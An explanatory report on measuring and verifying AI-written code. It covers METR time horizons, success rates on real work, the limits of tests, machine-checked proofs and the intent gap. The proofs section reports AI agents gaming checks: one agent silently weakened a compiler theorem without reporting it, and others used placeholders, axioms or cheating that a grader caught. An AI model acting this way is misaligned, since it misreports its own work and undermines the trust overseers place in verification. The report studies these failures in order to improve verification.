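The formula's estimates are too optimistic each time, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.4, probably because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard for a model. In fact, some short tasks require things the model is bad at, which lowers the success rate at short lengths, while tasks that suit the model keep the rate up at longer lengths.

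The uncertainty is much larger at 99%. Extending METR's logistic curve to 99% with the figures in the table gives about 10 minutes for Mythos Preview, close to the simple formula's 14. For Opus 4.5, the curve gives about 7 seconds and the formula gives 4 minutes, and neither number should be taken literally.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar speeds. But the two do not always rise together from one model to the next. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, which was little improvement for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

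### METR's update of November 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over six years. In a later revision, METR enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. The revision also showed how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and an early GPT-4's fell by 57%, although the models themselves had not changed.

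The larger collection soon became too easy for models as well. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and by early 2026 too few were hard enough. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

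METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds harder tasks, including some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and this is a 50% horizon, the constant-risk formula gives about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. Both estimates are probably too high, for the same reason as with the earlier models.

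The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats each task's human completion time as exactly known, although many times rest on a few attempts and some are guesses for tasks that no person completed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data for this reason in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and they would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. The doubling time could still be biased if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

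For the update, METR also tested models on work in which success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. Models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. They also designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff reportedly found none of these designs useful, yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task. These statements seem inconsistent unless the bar is lower than real usefulness or the first statement refers to a different set of designs. Either way, models have improved, because METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

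One explanation for the gap is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, as in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing what to investigate next. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

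Software development includes both kinds of work. An agent can test whether the museum's function counts correctly, but not whether the next developer can follow the design.

### How models do on real work

Companies have begun to publish success rates from their own work, which is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The type of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models for users.

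The constant-risk formula converts a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks into a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours, far below a work week. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam compares these estimates with horizons that other forecasters had extrapolated from models' scores on general benchmarks, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long.

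Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours might then take an OpenAI researcher one hour. This still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. The extrapolated horizons are also uncertain, since they rest on a rule of thumb about how benchmark scores relate to task length. The 4 hours for Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Naam is right that developers should not expect METR's horizons in everyday work. But in the OpenAI figures, success on the longer tasks also more than doubled in seven months.

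In the first round of a test by Epoch AI, from October, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each result against a rubric, a list of points it would expect an employee's work to meet. Hong and colleagues report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the points on average. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. When Epoch gave Fable many examples of its graphic style, the model still produced a cluttered chart.

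A model that scores 65% has not done 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work, and a person must find the faults before anyone can fix them. Rubric points compound in the same way as steps. If a model met each of ten points 65% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten in about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per point, it would still miss at least one point in about 40% of attempts. Real points are not independent, but the calculation suggests why partial scores can climb for a long time before anybody hands over the task. Once a model reaches the standard, the handover can happen quickly. Epoch removed one simple task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and now partly automates that step.

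The second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the standard of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are about level on the index, so a developer choosing between them by benchmark scores would not have expected a 17-point difference.

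Hong also found that the models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. This weakens self-correction where it is most needed, on research plans and designs, because an agent has to rely on its own judgment of quality there, whereas a failing test can reveal errors in code. Both rounds cover few tasks at one organisation, and most of the tasks are not programming, so the results are better evidence about the planning, analysis and explanation that surround code than about code itself.

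### What functional tests miss

Benchmarks for coding mostly use functional tests, which run a program and check what it does. SWE-bench, one of the best known, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and counts the model's patch as correct if the project's tests pass. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers, the people who run such projects, rejected half of the pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or because they broke the project's conventions. In separate work, METR found that agents' success rates dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

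Maintainers reject people's work too, so a rejection rate of one half should be compared with the rate for people. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, projects merged agents' pull requests only somewhat less often than people's. But those were mostly routine tasks, and the people directing the agents could discard bad results before submitting them. SWE-bench patches aren't filtered this way, so a rate of one half is probably closer to what an unsupervised agent would achieve on ordinary bug reports. Neither result shows how much work a rejected change needs, which can range from a few minutes renaming variables to match a project's conventions to starting again because the design is poor.

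These tests leave out qualities such as maintainability, meaning how easily people can change a program later. Suppose the museum's website already has a function that reads the server's log, and an agent writes a second one for the new endpoint. Every test passes, but when the log format changes, someone has to find and fix both functions. If they miss one, two parts of the site will give different results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that software quality remains a weakness of the agents at OpenAI, and that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A success rate that counts such work as finished would overstate how much effort the agent had saved.

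Security flaws are even harder to catch with functional tests, because those tests check that a program does what it should on expected input, and attackers look for input that nobody expected. In the museum's case, a stranger could request a page whose address contains a fragment of program code. The page doesn't exist, but the server logs the request. After several thousand such requests, the address is among the ten most common, and the endpoint returns it. If the press office's screen displays the list without first making such text harmless, the browser of whoever opens it will run the stranger's code, even though the function has counted every address correctly.

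For security, pass^k is the more relevant measure because an attacker needs only one flaw. If each change to a program independently has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw, the chance that 100 changes introduce none is 37%, the same as for the agent with 100 steps. An agent can often recover from a wrong step because something visibly breaks, but nothing visibly breaks when it introduces a hidden security flaw.

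## Verification by machine: tests and formal proofs

Another test would close the security gap in the museum's endpoint, but no other gap. A formal proof can cover every possible input, but for decades proofs took so much expert labour that hardly any commercial software had one. AI models now do much of that labour.

### What a passing test shows

A passing test shows that the program gave the expected output on one input. The test with the museum's twelve-line log shows that the function counts those twelve lines correctly. It also gives some reason to expect a correct count for similar logs, since a function that can count twelve lines rarely fails on thirteen. But it gives little reason to expect a correct count if a log has a damaged line or is too large to fit in the server's memory.

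Even a simple function can have too many possible inputs to test them all. One that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to try every one.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests miss on real bug reports. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix 500 problems from SWE-bench, and 85.0% of its patches passed the projects' own tests, which the model could not see. For each patch that passed, an AI auditor then tried to write a new test that the patch would fail but the developers' original fix would pass. Patches for 58.2% of the 500 problems passed this check too, so nearly a third of the patches that had passed the projects' tests behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. Some of these differences may be harmless, because bug reports often don't specify what should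 happen in rare cases, but the projects' tests had missed all of them.

### The oracle problem

To write a test, someone has to know the right output. Testers call the source of that output an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. A person can count the lines in a twelve-line log by hand, but for a log with 40 million lines, the obvious shortcut is to run the program and copy down its answer, which doesn't show whether the answer is right.

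A coding agent that writes its tests after its code can easily take the shortcut of copying the expected results from the code's own output. Suppose its function treats /visit and /visit/ as two pages, although both addresses lead to the same one. The agent runs the function on a sample log, gets 310 visits for one and 290 for the other, and writes a test that expects those numbers. The test passes. If a developer later corrects the function so that it reports 600 visits to one page, the test fails, which makes the correction look like a mistake. Such tests help detect changes in behaviour, but they are not evidence that the original behaviour was correct.

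Tests are more helpful when they don't depend on the code. Developers can write them first, or have someone else write them from the specification. They can also run an older program that did the same job and compare the outputs. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program unexpected inputs and checks for crashes, which are wrong whatever the correct output is. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, give the example of FreeType, which draws fonts on more than a billion devices. Google's fuzzing service found a memory error in FreeType within hours of the change that introduced it. But a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss a wrong visit count.

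Gu and colleagues also describe mutation testing, a way to evaluate tests. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and checks whether any test fails. The mutation score is the share of changes that the tests catch. The test with 310 and 290 might score well even though both numbers are wrong, because many changes to the counting would alter one of them.

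In property-based testing, the developer states a property that must hold for every input, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. For the museum's endpoint, the list must contain at most ten addresses, each of them must occur in the log, and no address left off the list may have more visits than an address on it. The developer doesn't have to know the right answer for any particular log. The generated inputs may still miss one on which the code fails. A formal proof can establish the same property for all inputs.

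### A proof, step by step

Suppose the endpoint also reports the number of visits to the busiest page. It uses this function, in which counts[0] is the first number in the list because programmers usually count from zero:

```
function largest(counts):
    best = counts[0]
    i = 1
    while i < length(counts):
        if counts[i] > best:
            best = counts[i]
        i = i + 1
    return best
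```

The specification has two parts. The precondition, which must be true when the function starts, is that the list contains at least one number. The postcondition, which must be true when the function finishes, is that the result occurs in the list and no number in the list is greater. If the postcondition did not require the result to occur in the list, a function that returned the total of all visits would also meet the specification.

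The loop is hard to reason about because it may run any number of times. The proof handles it with a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and after every round. Here the invariant is that i is at most the length of the list and that best is the largest of the first i numbers.

1. At the start, the precondition guarantees that there is a first number. Since i is 1 and best is that number, the invariant is true.
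2. Suppose the invariant is true and the loop runs once more. If the next number is greater than best, it becomes the new best, and it is also greater than everything before it. Otherwise best stays as it is. Either way, the invariant is true again once i has gone up by one.
3. The loop stops when i reaches the length of the list. The first i numbers are then the whole list, so the invariant gives the postcondition.
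4. The loop does stop, because i goes up by one in every round.

The proof doesn't depend on how long the list is or which numbers are in it. Suppose the programmer had written "length(counts) − 1" in the loop condition, a common slip that makes the function ignore the last number. Every test in which the busiest page isn't last would still pass, but the proof would fail at step 3 because the invariant would cover every number except the last one.

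Software for writing such proofs comes in two main kinds. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, the developer writes the precondition, the postcondition and hints such as the invariant, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest. Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) need a fuller proof, which a person or a model builds step by step.

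### Why the author of a proof does not matter

No procedure can find a proof for every true statement, but checking a finished proof is mechanical. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a division of work in which a person or a machine constructs the proof and a small program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. An agent's own tests can repeat its mistakes, but a sound checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

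Developers therefore need to trust the checker, which is far smaller than the programs it is used on. They can also use more than one checker. The Lean project (2026) lists independent checkers written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Dafny and Verus require more trust because their solvers are large programs.

Even if the checker accepts no false steps, an agent can still cheat by leaving out part of the proof. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and Verus lets a programmer assume a statement without proving it. An agent could also add whatever it needs as an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. Software can screen for all three.

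A change to the theorem is harder to notice. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes such a case. Claude Code was proving that one stage of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form machines can run, preserves a program's meaning. It got stuck on programs that never finish, so it removed a condition from the theorem without reporting the difficulty and proved the weaker version. The checker correctly accepted the proof, because the weaker theorem was true. The change was discovered only when a later theorem needed the missing condition. Someone who relies on a machine-checked proof can skip the proof but has to read the theorem and the list of axioms.

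### What proofs used to cost

Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* that it took roughly 100,000 lines of Rocq proof to verify the 42,000 lines of code in CompCert, a compiler for the language C. Elsewhere they say the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, presumably because they count the code differently. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) recalls that the developers of seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system), later found they had spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and had written more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C.

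Some organisations have considered formal verification worth the effort. Airbus uses the verified compiler CompCert for aircraft control systems, and Firefox, Chrome and Android contain verified cryptographic code. But Brun and colleagues estimate that the verified share of all software shipped today is "virtually nil". Even Amazon, which can afford specialists, verified only the critical parts of the design of its S3 storage service.

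### From specification to code to proof

Brun and colleagues propose to automate the whole process and hope to see this working within five to ten years. In their pipeline, one tool questions the user and turns the answers into a formal specification. A second tool writes code to meet the specification, preferably in a style that is easy to verify, and a third writes the proof.

A failed proof can also send the work back to an earlier stage. The verifier can sometimes produce a counterexample, an input on which the code violates the specification. If the code is at fault, the second tool rewrites it. If the user decides that the program's behaviour on that input is right, the specification has to change.

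Many of the systems that Brun and colleagues surveyed handle the third stage by searching for a proof one step at a time. A model generates several possible next steps, the proof assistant discards those that cause errors, and the search continues from the rest. Because the checker can verify a correct proof immediately, one success in many attempts is enough, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

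These systems proved 50–60% of the theorems in various benchmarks. Brun and colleagues listed several obstacles to doing better: models had few existing proofs to learn from, the tools did not cover the most popular programming languages, and finding the right loop invariant still depended partly on intuition.

### How well models write program proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write both the code and the proof. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages between attempts. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny's solver does much of the proving itself, which probably explains part of the gap, but the tasks also differed. Most of the Lean tasks came from a collection that often requires several functions and a proof that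 they work together. The success rate on the simpler task of proving existing Dafny code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Most of these tasks involve a single function, and a few of the specifications were so loose that a trivial program met them. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) uses real systems instead. Its tasks are 849 functions and lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove larger ones) with their proofs removed, taken from eight verified Rust projects, including an operating system and a memory allocator. The specifications averaged 498 lines per task. The weakest model, o4-mini, proved 17% of the tasks when run as an ordinary coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94%. Opus 4.5 did about as well on a project whose code was not yet public, so memorised proofs don't explain its high score. Models also completed 33 proofs that experts on one operating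 system project had not yet finished.

Opus 4.5 cost $13.65 per task on average, or about $11,600 for all 849. But people had already designed these systems, specified them and, for about half of the tasks, stated the lemmas that the proof would need. When Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas from those tasks, Opus 4.5's success rate on them fell from 92% to 87%. On the hardest project, its success rate was only 41%, at $96 per task.

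*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested whether agents could write all the code for a project and prove that it met its specifications. The agents worked on 43 real projects adapted to Lean, with fixed specifications and 90 minutes per project. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 of the 43, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. Of the specifications GPT-5.5 failed to prove, 14% failed because the grader rejected its work as cheating.

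| Benchmark | What the agent had to write | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Code and proof, mostly for one function | 82% (Dafny), 44% (Verus), 27% (Lean) |
| Yang and colleagues | Proof of one function or lemma in a real system | 94% |
| Ye and colleagues | Code and proofs for a whole project | 27 of 43 projects |

GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications in Ye and colleagues' benchmark. Many of the rest depended on the same missing lemmas, which agents never found when they tried to prove each specification separately. In the successful runs, the agents first built a library of shared lemmas. More time might have helped the Claude models, which were still writing proofs when time ran out. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so these scores are better taken as a minimum for late 2026.

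Proofs also suit the training method that has made models good at coding, because a checker can score each attempt with little compute. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a way to produce training material in bulk. Software translated 2,045 Rust programs into Lean and generated 11,533 candidate specifications, which a prover then tried to prove or refute. This partly addresses the shortage of examples that Brun and colleagues worried about.

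In Ma and colleagues' experiment on 500 ordinary bug reports, Opus 4.8 resolved about 95% of the problems when it had a verifier and a correct formal specification, compared with 85% without them. Part of the gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change, but agents given only that information still resolved about seven percentage points fewer problems than those with the full specification. Agents that had to write the specification themselves showed no improvement.

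### Verified systems

Paraskevopoulou's compiler proof shows how much faster proofs can be written outside benchmarks. Human experts had needed several months to write a closely related proof of about 5,300 lines. Claude Code used that proof as a template and wrote the new one, about 7,800 lines long, in roughly 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou supervised intermittently and did not record how long that took, so the saving in human labour is uncertain. However, an earlier attempt to write the same proof by hand had stalled.

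Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small but complete operating system kernel used for teaching. Claude Code wrote the proofs. The main theorem is about what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This requires the kernel to manage memory, files and interrupts correctly on eight processor cores, and to recover from a power failure at any moment. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it.

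The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof, which also covers a few user programs, has about 1.6 million. This is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with just over 20 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because Kaashoek and Zeldovich reasoned about individual steps inside each machine instruction. Length also matters less when nobody has to write or read the proof. The project took 102 days, including building the framework for it. However, the two researchers are experts, and they designed the overall plan and the intermediate specifications themselves. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

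Other results cover a wider range of programs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports that Claude Code, working through ten steps with human review, verified more than 30 published algorithms. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an experiment in which a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and then proved the result correct. *ImperialViolet* describes building a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean and reports that several models could prove strong properties of one function in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

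Most AI-written code still comes without a proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives the example of a C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents. The agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler can build working versions of several large programs, but nobody was verifying it.

### What proofs in mathematics suggest

Mathematics offers further evidence that formal proofs now take less work. When OpenAI announced a major AI-written proof in September 2026, it had already formalized all the results in Lean. A complete formal proof was once a separate project that might follow a discovery years later. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on similar problems, had Lean-checked proofs of three results. He held back a fourth, about a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, until its check was finished.

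If models can formalise new research mathematics, hard reasoning is unlikely to be the obstacle to verifying ordinary software. Program proofs are often shallow by comparison, but long and full of cases. Verifying software also has difficulties that mathematics lacks. A program may need hundreds of lines of specification that hardly anyone has read, while a famous conjecture usually fits into a few lines that many experts have read. Programs may also have to run fast and work with hardware such as disk drives, and their requirements often change after a proof is finished.

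### Bugs outside the proved part

A proof covers only the code and the properties in its theorem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a Claude agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests on a verified version of zlib and found no memory errors in the library's own code. The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that opens archive files, where a 156-byte file that claimed to contain an enormous amount of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, so it affected many other programs too.

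According to the same article, in 2011 researchers testing the CompCert compiler with randomly generated C programs found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. In both cases, the proofs held and the bugs were in code they did not cover.

A theorem can also fail to cover some of the ways people use a program. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses a system whose agents prove open-source libraries correct using specifications derived from existing fuzzing tests. Each proof covers only the order of calls in the fuzzing test. If the test opens a file, reads it and closes it, the proof does not cover a program that closes the file twice. Similarly, a proof that the museum's endpoint counts correctly would not rule out its security flaw unless someone had also specified that the output must never contain code a browser would run.

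One remedy is to prove more of the software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the bytes of the finished kernel file rather than its source code, so a compiler bug could not undermine their theorem. As proofs take less work, it becomes reasonable to cover the archive reader as well as the compression. Even a partial proof is valuable, because testers can then concentrate on the unproven parts.

### Hardware, libraries and concurrency

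Every proof rests on assumptions. The xv6 theorem assumes that the processor, memory and disk behave as a formal model describes. For the processor, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the model adopted by the organisation that maintains the RISC-V design, and found a bug in it. They also learned, from a case their proof had missed, that an ordinary program can put a RISC-V core to sleep. Even models this detailed can therefore contain errors, but trying to prove things about them exposes errors. The theorem would still not cover a chip that reordered its memory accesses more freely than the model allows.

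Libraries raise the same difficulty in everyday programming. A fix in a Python project may call dozens of existing functions that nobody has verified. Ma and colleagues summarised each one in an axiom, then fuzzed the real function to look for violations. The verified version of a fix was written in another language, so they also checked that it matched the Python code, partly by running both on at least 100,000 inputs. They acknowledge that the resulting guarantee depends on testing where verified and unverified code meet, so it is not an end-to-end proof.

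Concurrency, in which several processes run at once, used to be a major obstacle to formal proofs. Suppose the museum's server keeps a running count of visits, and two visitors arrive together. Two processes each read 41, add one and store 42, so the server loses a visit. A test may run a thousand times without revealing the error, because it depends on exact timing. Concurrent separation logic makes a proof manageable by tracking which process owns which piece of memory. A process may change the count only while it owns it, and a lock passes ownership from one process to the next, so the proof can deal with one process at a time.

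Agents can now work in this logic, as the xv6 proof shows. It is less clear how well they would do on unfamiliar concurrent programs without expert guidance, partly because few benchmarks test this. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that the benchmarks drawn from real Rocq projects leave out concurrency, and Ye and colleagues left most concurrent software out of theirs.

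Proofs that a program will eventually do something are also less common than proofs that it will never do anything wrong. The xv6 theorem would be true of a system that printed nothing, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the kernel to confirm that it responds. The project on which Opus 4.5 managed only 41% includes proofs of eventual progress. The xv6 theorem also doesn't rule out one program reading another's data.

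### Speed

Verified code can be slow. ImperialViolet's decompressor took ten times as long as the standard one. In five of Ye and colleagues' runs, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. The new versions were correct, and the agents proved all 250 of their specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. But the specifications did not cover speed, so the slowdown did not count against the agents. A team that cares about speed has to measure it separately or include a limit in the specification.

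Verified code can be fast. The verified cryptography in web browsers is fast enough for daily use, and nobody designed or wrote xv6 with verification in mind. Efficient code is harder to prove correct, but as models improve, developers will have less reason to simplify a program to make the proof easier.

### When the code changes

A small edit can break a long proof. If the museum's team changes how the endpoint stores its counts, the old loop invariant may no longer make sense, and every lemma that depends on it may fail. The seL4 developers had to structure their proofs so that repairing them after a change would take less effort. Ye and colleagues saw agents rewrite one part of a project and break proofs in other parts. Paraskevopoulou found that Claude Code's repairs often went in circles, with one fix causing the next error.

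Maintenance matters more than the first version for most software. Brun and colleagues cite an estimate that about three quarters of software updates add features or adapt the program to new environments rather than fix bugs. Such updates often change the specification along with the code. The benchmarks described here measure how well agents produce proofs, and Ye and colleagues list maintenance as future work.

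An agent does not have to repair an old proof if it can easily write a new one. ImperialViolet suggests that careful proof structure may therefore matter less, but allows that the effort could grow too fast in large systems. The xv6 project is somewhat encouraging here, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved the entire development from Rocq to Lean. The theorem needs more care than the proof. When the museum's log format changes, an agent may be able to prove the new code correct overnight, but someone still has to decide what "correct" means for the new format.

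## Intent: whether the assistant builds what was wanted

Deciding what "correct" means is hard because people rarely put everything they want into a request. In the museum's case, the literal instruction was to show which pages the public reads most. The specification was to list the ten most frequent addresses in the log, but the intent was also to exclude logos and search engine crawlers. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what the program does.

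An assistant can build exactly what the user wanted and still build something it should not, because the program also affects other people. Suppose the address of each online booking page contains the buyer's name. An endpoint that listed every address would give a press office the complete figures it wanted, but it would also reveal who the buyers were.

### One request, two programs

Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3]. Keeping one copy suits a mailing list on which nobody should get two letters, while dropping every copy suits a museum's list of ticket numbers if a repeated number means that somebody has forged a ticket and the museum wants only the tickets it can be sure of.

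Lahiri, who discusses the same request with a longer list, gives this as a typical answer from a model:

```
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

It keeps one copy of each number. The code runs and looks right, so a user who wanted the other interpretation may not notice the difference for a long time.

Asking whether [1, 2, 2, 3] should give [1, 2, 3] settles the matter, because the answer is yes only under the first reading. Asking about [1, 2, 3] would not help, since both readings leave that list unchanged. Other ambiguities would need their own questions. For example, [2, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1] if the function keeps the first copy and [1, 2] if it keeps the last.

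*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that finds such questions automatically. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and the tool runs every test on every program. It then asks the user about the test that divides the candidates most evenly, which it measures by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger one. A five-five split scores 1, and a nine-one split scores 1/9. An even split eliminates half of the candidates whatever the user answers, so three such questions can reduce eight candidates to one.

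The method works only when the candidates behave differently. If every candidate for the museum's endpoint counted the logo, no test would distinguish them on that point, and the tool would never ask about it.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the tool with 15 Python programmers, more than half of them from universities. In each of three tasks, participants looked for the correct program among five suggestions, four of which had bugs. Those who saw only the suggestions judged correctly 40% of the time. Those who first said whether two proposed tests were right, which removed one or two bad suggestions, judged correctly 84% of the time. Those who had to supply the expected outputs themselves judged correctly 64% of the time, which is not a statistically significant improvement on 40% in a study this small.

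One task shows why supplying an output is riskier than approving one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. After a mistake like that, the tool discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would have approved a 3 if the tool had proposed it.

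### Specifications that a useless program meets

A formal specification can miss the developer's intent, just as a request in ordinary language can. Suppose a developer wants a sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to specify that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

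Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require every element occurring in both lists to be in the result. An automatic check found the flaw. The check changes the known correct output for an input to a wrong one and tests whether the specification rejects it.

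Lahiri's own specification for the second reading of "remove duplicates" has a similar gap. It requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. For [1, 2, 2, 3], these conditions accept [1, 3] but also [1, 1, 3], because neither limits how often a number appears in the result.

### Lahiri's case for specifications as the central challenge

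Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software is translating informal intent into checkable specifications. AI writes more plausible-looking code than people can review, so they need a separate specification to check it against. Test runners, solvers and proof checkers can do the checking, but only after someone supplies the specification.

Specifications need not be complete to be useful. Lahiri describes a range, shown here with the second reading of "remove duplicates" where it applies:

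| Kind of specification | Example | How software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 2, 3] must give [1, 3] | Runs the function on that input |
| Code contract | A condition on the result, written into the program | Evaluates the condition each time the function runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition for all possible lists, in a language such as Dafny or Verus | Proves it before the program runs |
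| Domain-specific language | A complete description of a network message format, in a notation made for such formats | Generates correct code from the description |

A team can begin with a few tests where a request is most ambiguous, and write fuller specifications where a failure would be serious. Lahiri cites early results from both lighter and fuller specifications. In a collection of real bugs from Java projects, conditions that models wrote for the functions' outputs caught one bug in eight. With fuller specifications, a system of several agents turned the published descriptions of 20 network formats into verified programs for reading them.

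Lahiri considers validating the specification the hardest part. Developers can test code against a specification, but they have nothing similar to test the specification against. The intent exists only in the user's head, so only the user can say whether the specification is right. The automatic check with altered outputs helps, but it starts from examples whose correct outputs someone has already confirmed.

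This is more true of some software than others. The network formats have public standards. Privacy law may also forbid the museum from publishing its visitors' names, whatever the press office wants, so the user is not the final judge on that point. But no standard defines what the press office means by "reads".

### How faithfully models write specifications

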